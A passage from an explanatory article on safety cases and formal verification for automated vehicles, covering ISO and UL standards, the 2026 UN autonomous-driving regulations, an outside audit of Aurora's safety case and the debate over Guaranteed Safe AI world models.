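Even with the two proofs, the whole argument is not a proof, because the third claim allows exceptions. The safety case also has to explain what happens when an exception occurs, for example by showing that a monitor detects the error in time.

Road data cannot replace the other evidence. By the 3/n rule, showing that a fleet has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one, and strictly speaking, each software update restarts the count. Road data are more useful for finding false assumptions, since a single encounter with a flooded road can be enough to reveal one.

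A safety case has to change along with the software. Torc, a developer of driverless trucks, wants its software development process to also produce the evidence for the safety case, including test results and links between requirements and code. Aurora, another developer, presents the status of its safety cases, including their assumptions and limitations, to a board of senior managers every quarter. The board can then approve, restrict or postpone planned operations.

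### What standards and rules require

None of the main standards for automated driving requires a formal proof about a neural network. ISO 26262, which covers faults in vehicle electronics, comes closest to requiring formal evidence, as it recommends formal verification of software units at the two highest of its four risk levels.

ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a working camera system that misses a pedestrian in glare. It calls for manufacturers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers data selection, training, testing and monitoring after release, and calls for an argument that the learned component is safe enough for its role. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a preliminary document that ISO can later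 replace with a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard, lists topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, these include biased or incomplete training data and inaccurate simulation models. UL points out that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety. A manufacturer could use a proof as evidence, but would also have to consider whether the model behind the proof is accurate. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) is the March 2022 edition, which a third edition replaced in 2023.

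On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two regulations with largely the same technical content. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

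Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gave member countries six months to object. More than a fifth of them would have to object to stop it. ERTICO, a European public-private partnership for intelligent transport systems, announced in *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that the rules would enter into force in late July, which is incorrect for this regulation. The guidance on interpreting the requirements was still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists it for discussion in September.

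The rules require manufacturers to run a safety management system, write a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as the validation methods. It does not list formal proof, though a manufacturer could include a proof in the safety case. In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules said the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the safety case and monitoring.

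In *The UN GTR for ADS*, the security company AUTOCRYPT summarises the required level of safety as at least that of a competent human driver. A model checker can't check this requirement directly, so an engineer first has to translate it into properties such as a minimum gap, and the safety case has to justify the translation.

### The outside review of Aurora's safety case

These rules depend heavily on safety cases, so it matters who assesses those cases. UL 4600 allows the independent assessor to be an employee of the manufacturer, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Aurora instead hired an outside firm, Edge Case, in the first quarter of 2026.

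The audit took three months. In its announcement, Edge Case says that it examined the structure of the whole safety case but only a sample of the claims, which it chose itself. It compared them with safety elements from NHTSA and with standards including UL 4600 and ISO 26262. It concluded that the safety case was well structured, largely in line with industry practice and actively maintained. The announcement does not give the number of claims sampled or mention any shortcomings.

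This judgement covers the argument and its supporting documents and does not measure how safely the trucks drive. An error in a claim outside the sample could have gone unnoticed.

The two companies also have close ties. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Symonds (2019) reported in *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* that he joined the board after leading the firm's seed funding round with the simulation company ANSYS. Edge Case states that he has no part in choosing projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. The firm is also connected to UL 4600, one of the standards it assesses against, because UL developed it with Philip Koopman, then of Edge Case Research. These ties don't show that the findings are wrong, but a reviewer without them would provide stronger evidence.

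### Can anyone validate a model of the world?

Proofs, safety cases and audits all depend on whether the model matches reality. Researchers who want to use proofs to make AI safe in general disagree about the same question. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a framework with three parts: a world model describing how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm.

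The cruise control benchmark is a small example of this framework. Its world model is a set of equations for two cars, its specification is a minimum distance between them, and its verifier is a reachability tool. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough for systems that could cause great harm, because tests cannot cover every situation.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world apply only to approximations of it. Detailed predictions also require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are rarely available. He considers the most serious threats from AI too complex to model well enough for a meaningful proof, and does not expect AI to remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

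Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that a guarantee is only as good as its world model, but denies that the model has to describe the whole world in detail. It can, she argues, cover a limited application and allow for uncertainty by including more behaviours than will occur.

Dickson's objection is hard to answer for camera images. In the landing study, 7.6% of the sampled estimates fell outside the contract that the safety proof assumed, and nobody has a model that covers every image a road can produce. Ammann's reply works better for the radio. The lane-change proof allows every pattern of packet loss, so no measurement of packet loss could contradict it.

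Such a broad model makes the car more cautious. Fan and colleagues also assumed nothing about how hard the car ahead can brake, so their protocol needs much longer gaps. A carmaker that wants shorter gaps has to assume more about the other cars and check those assumptions whenever the cars, their software or the roads change.
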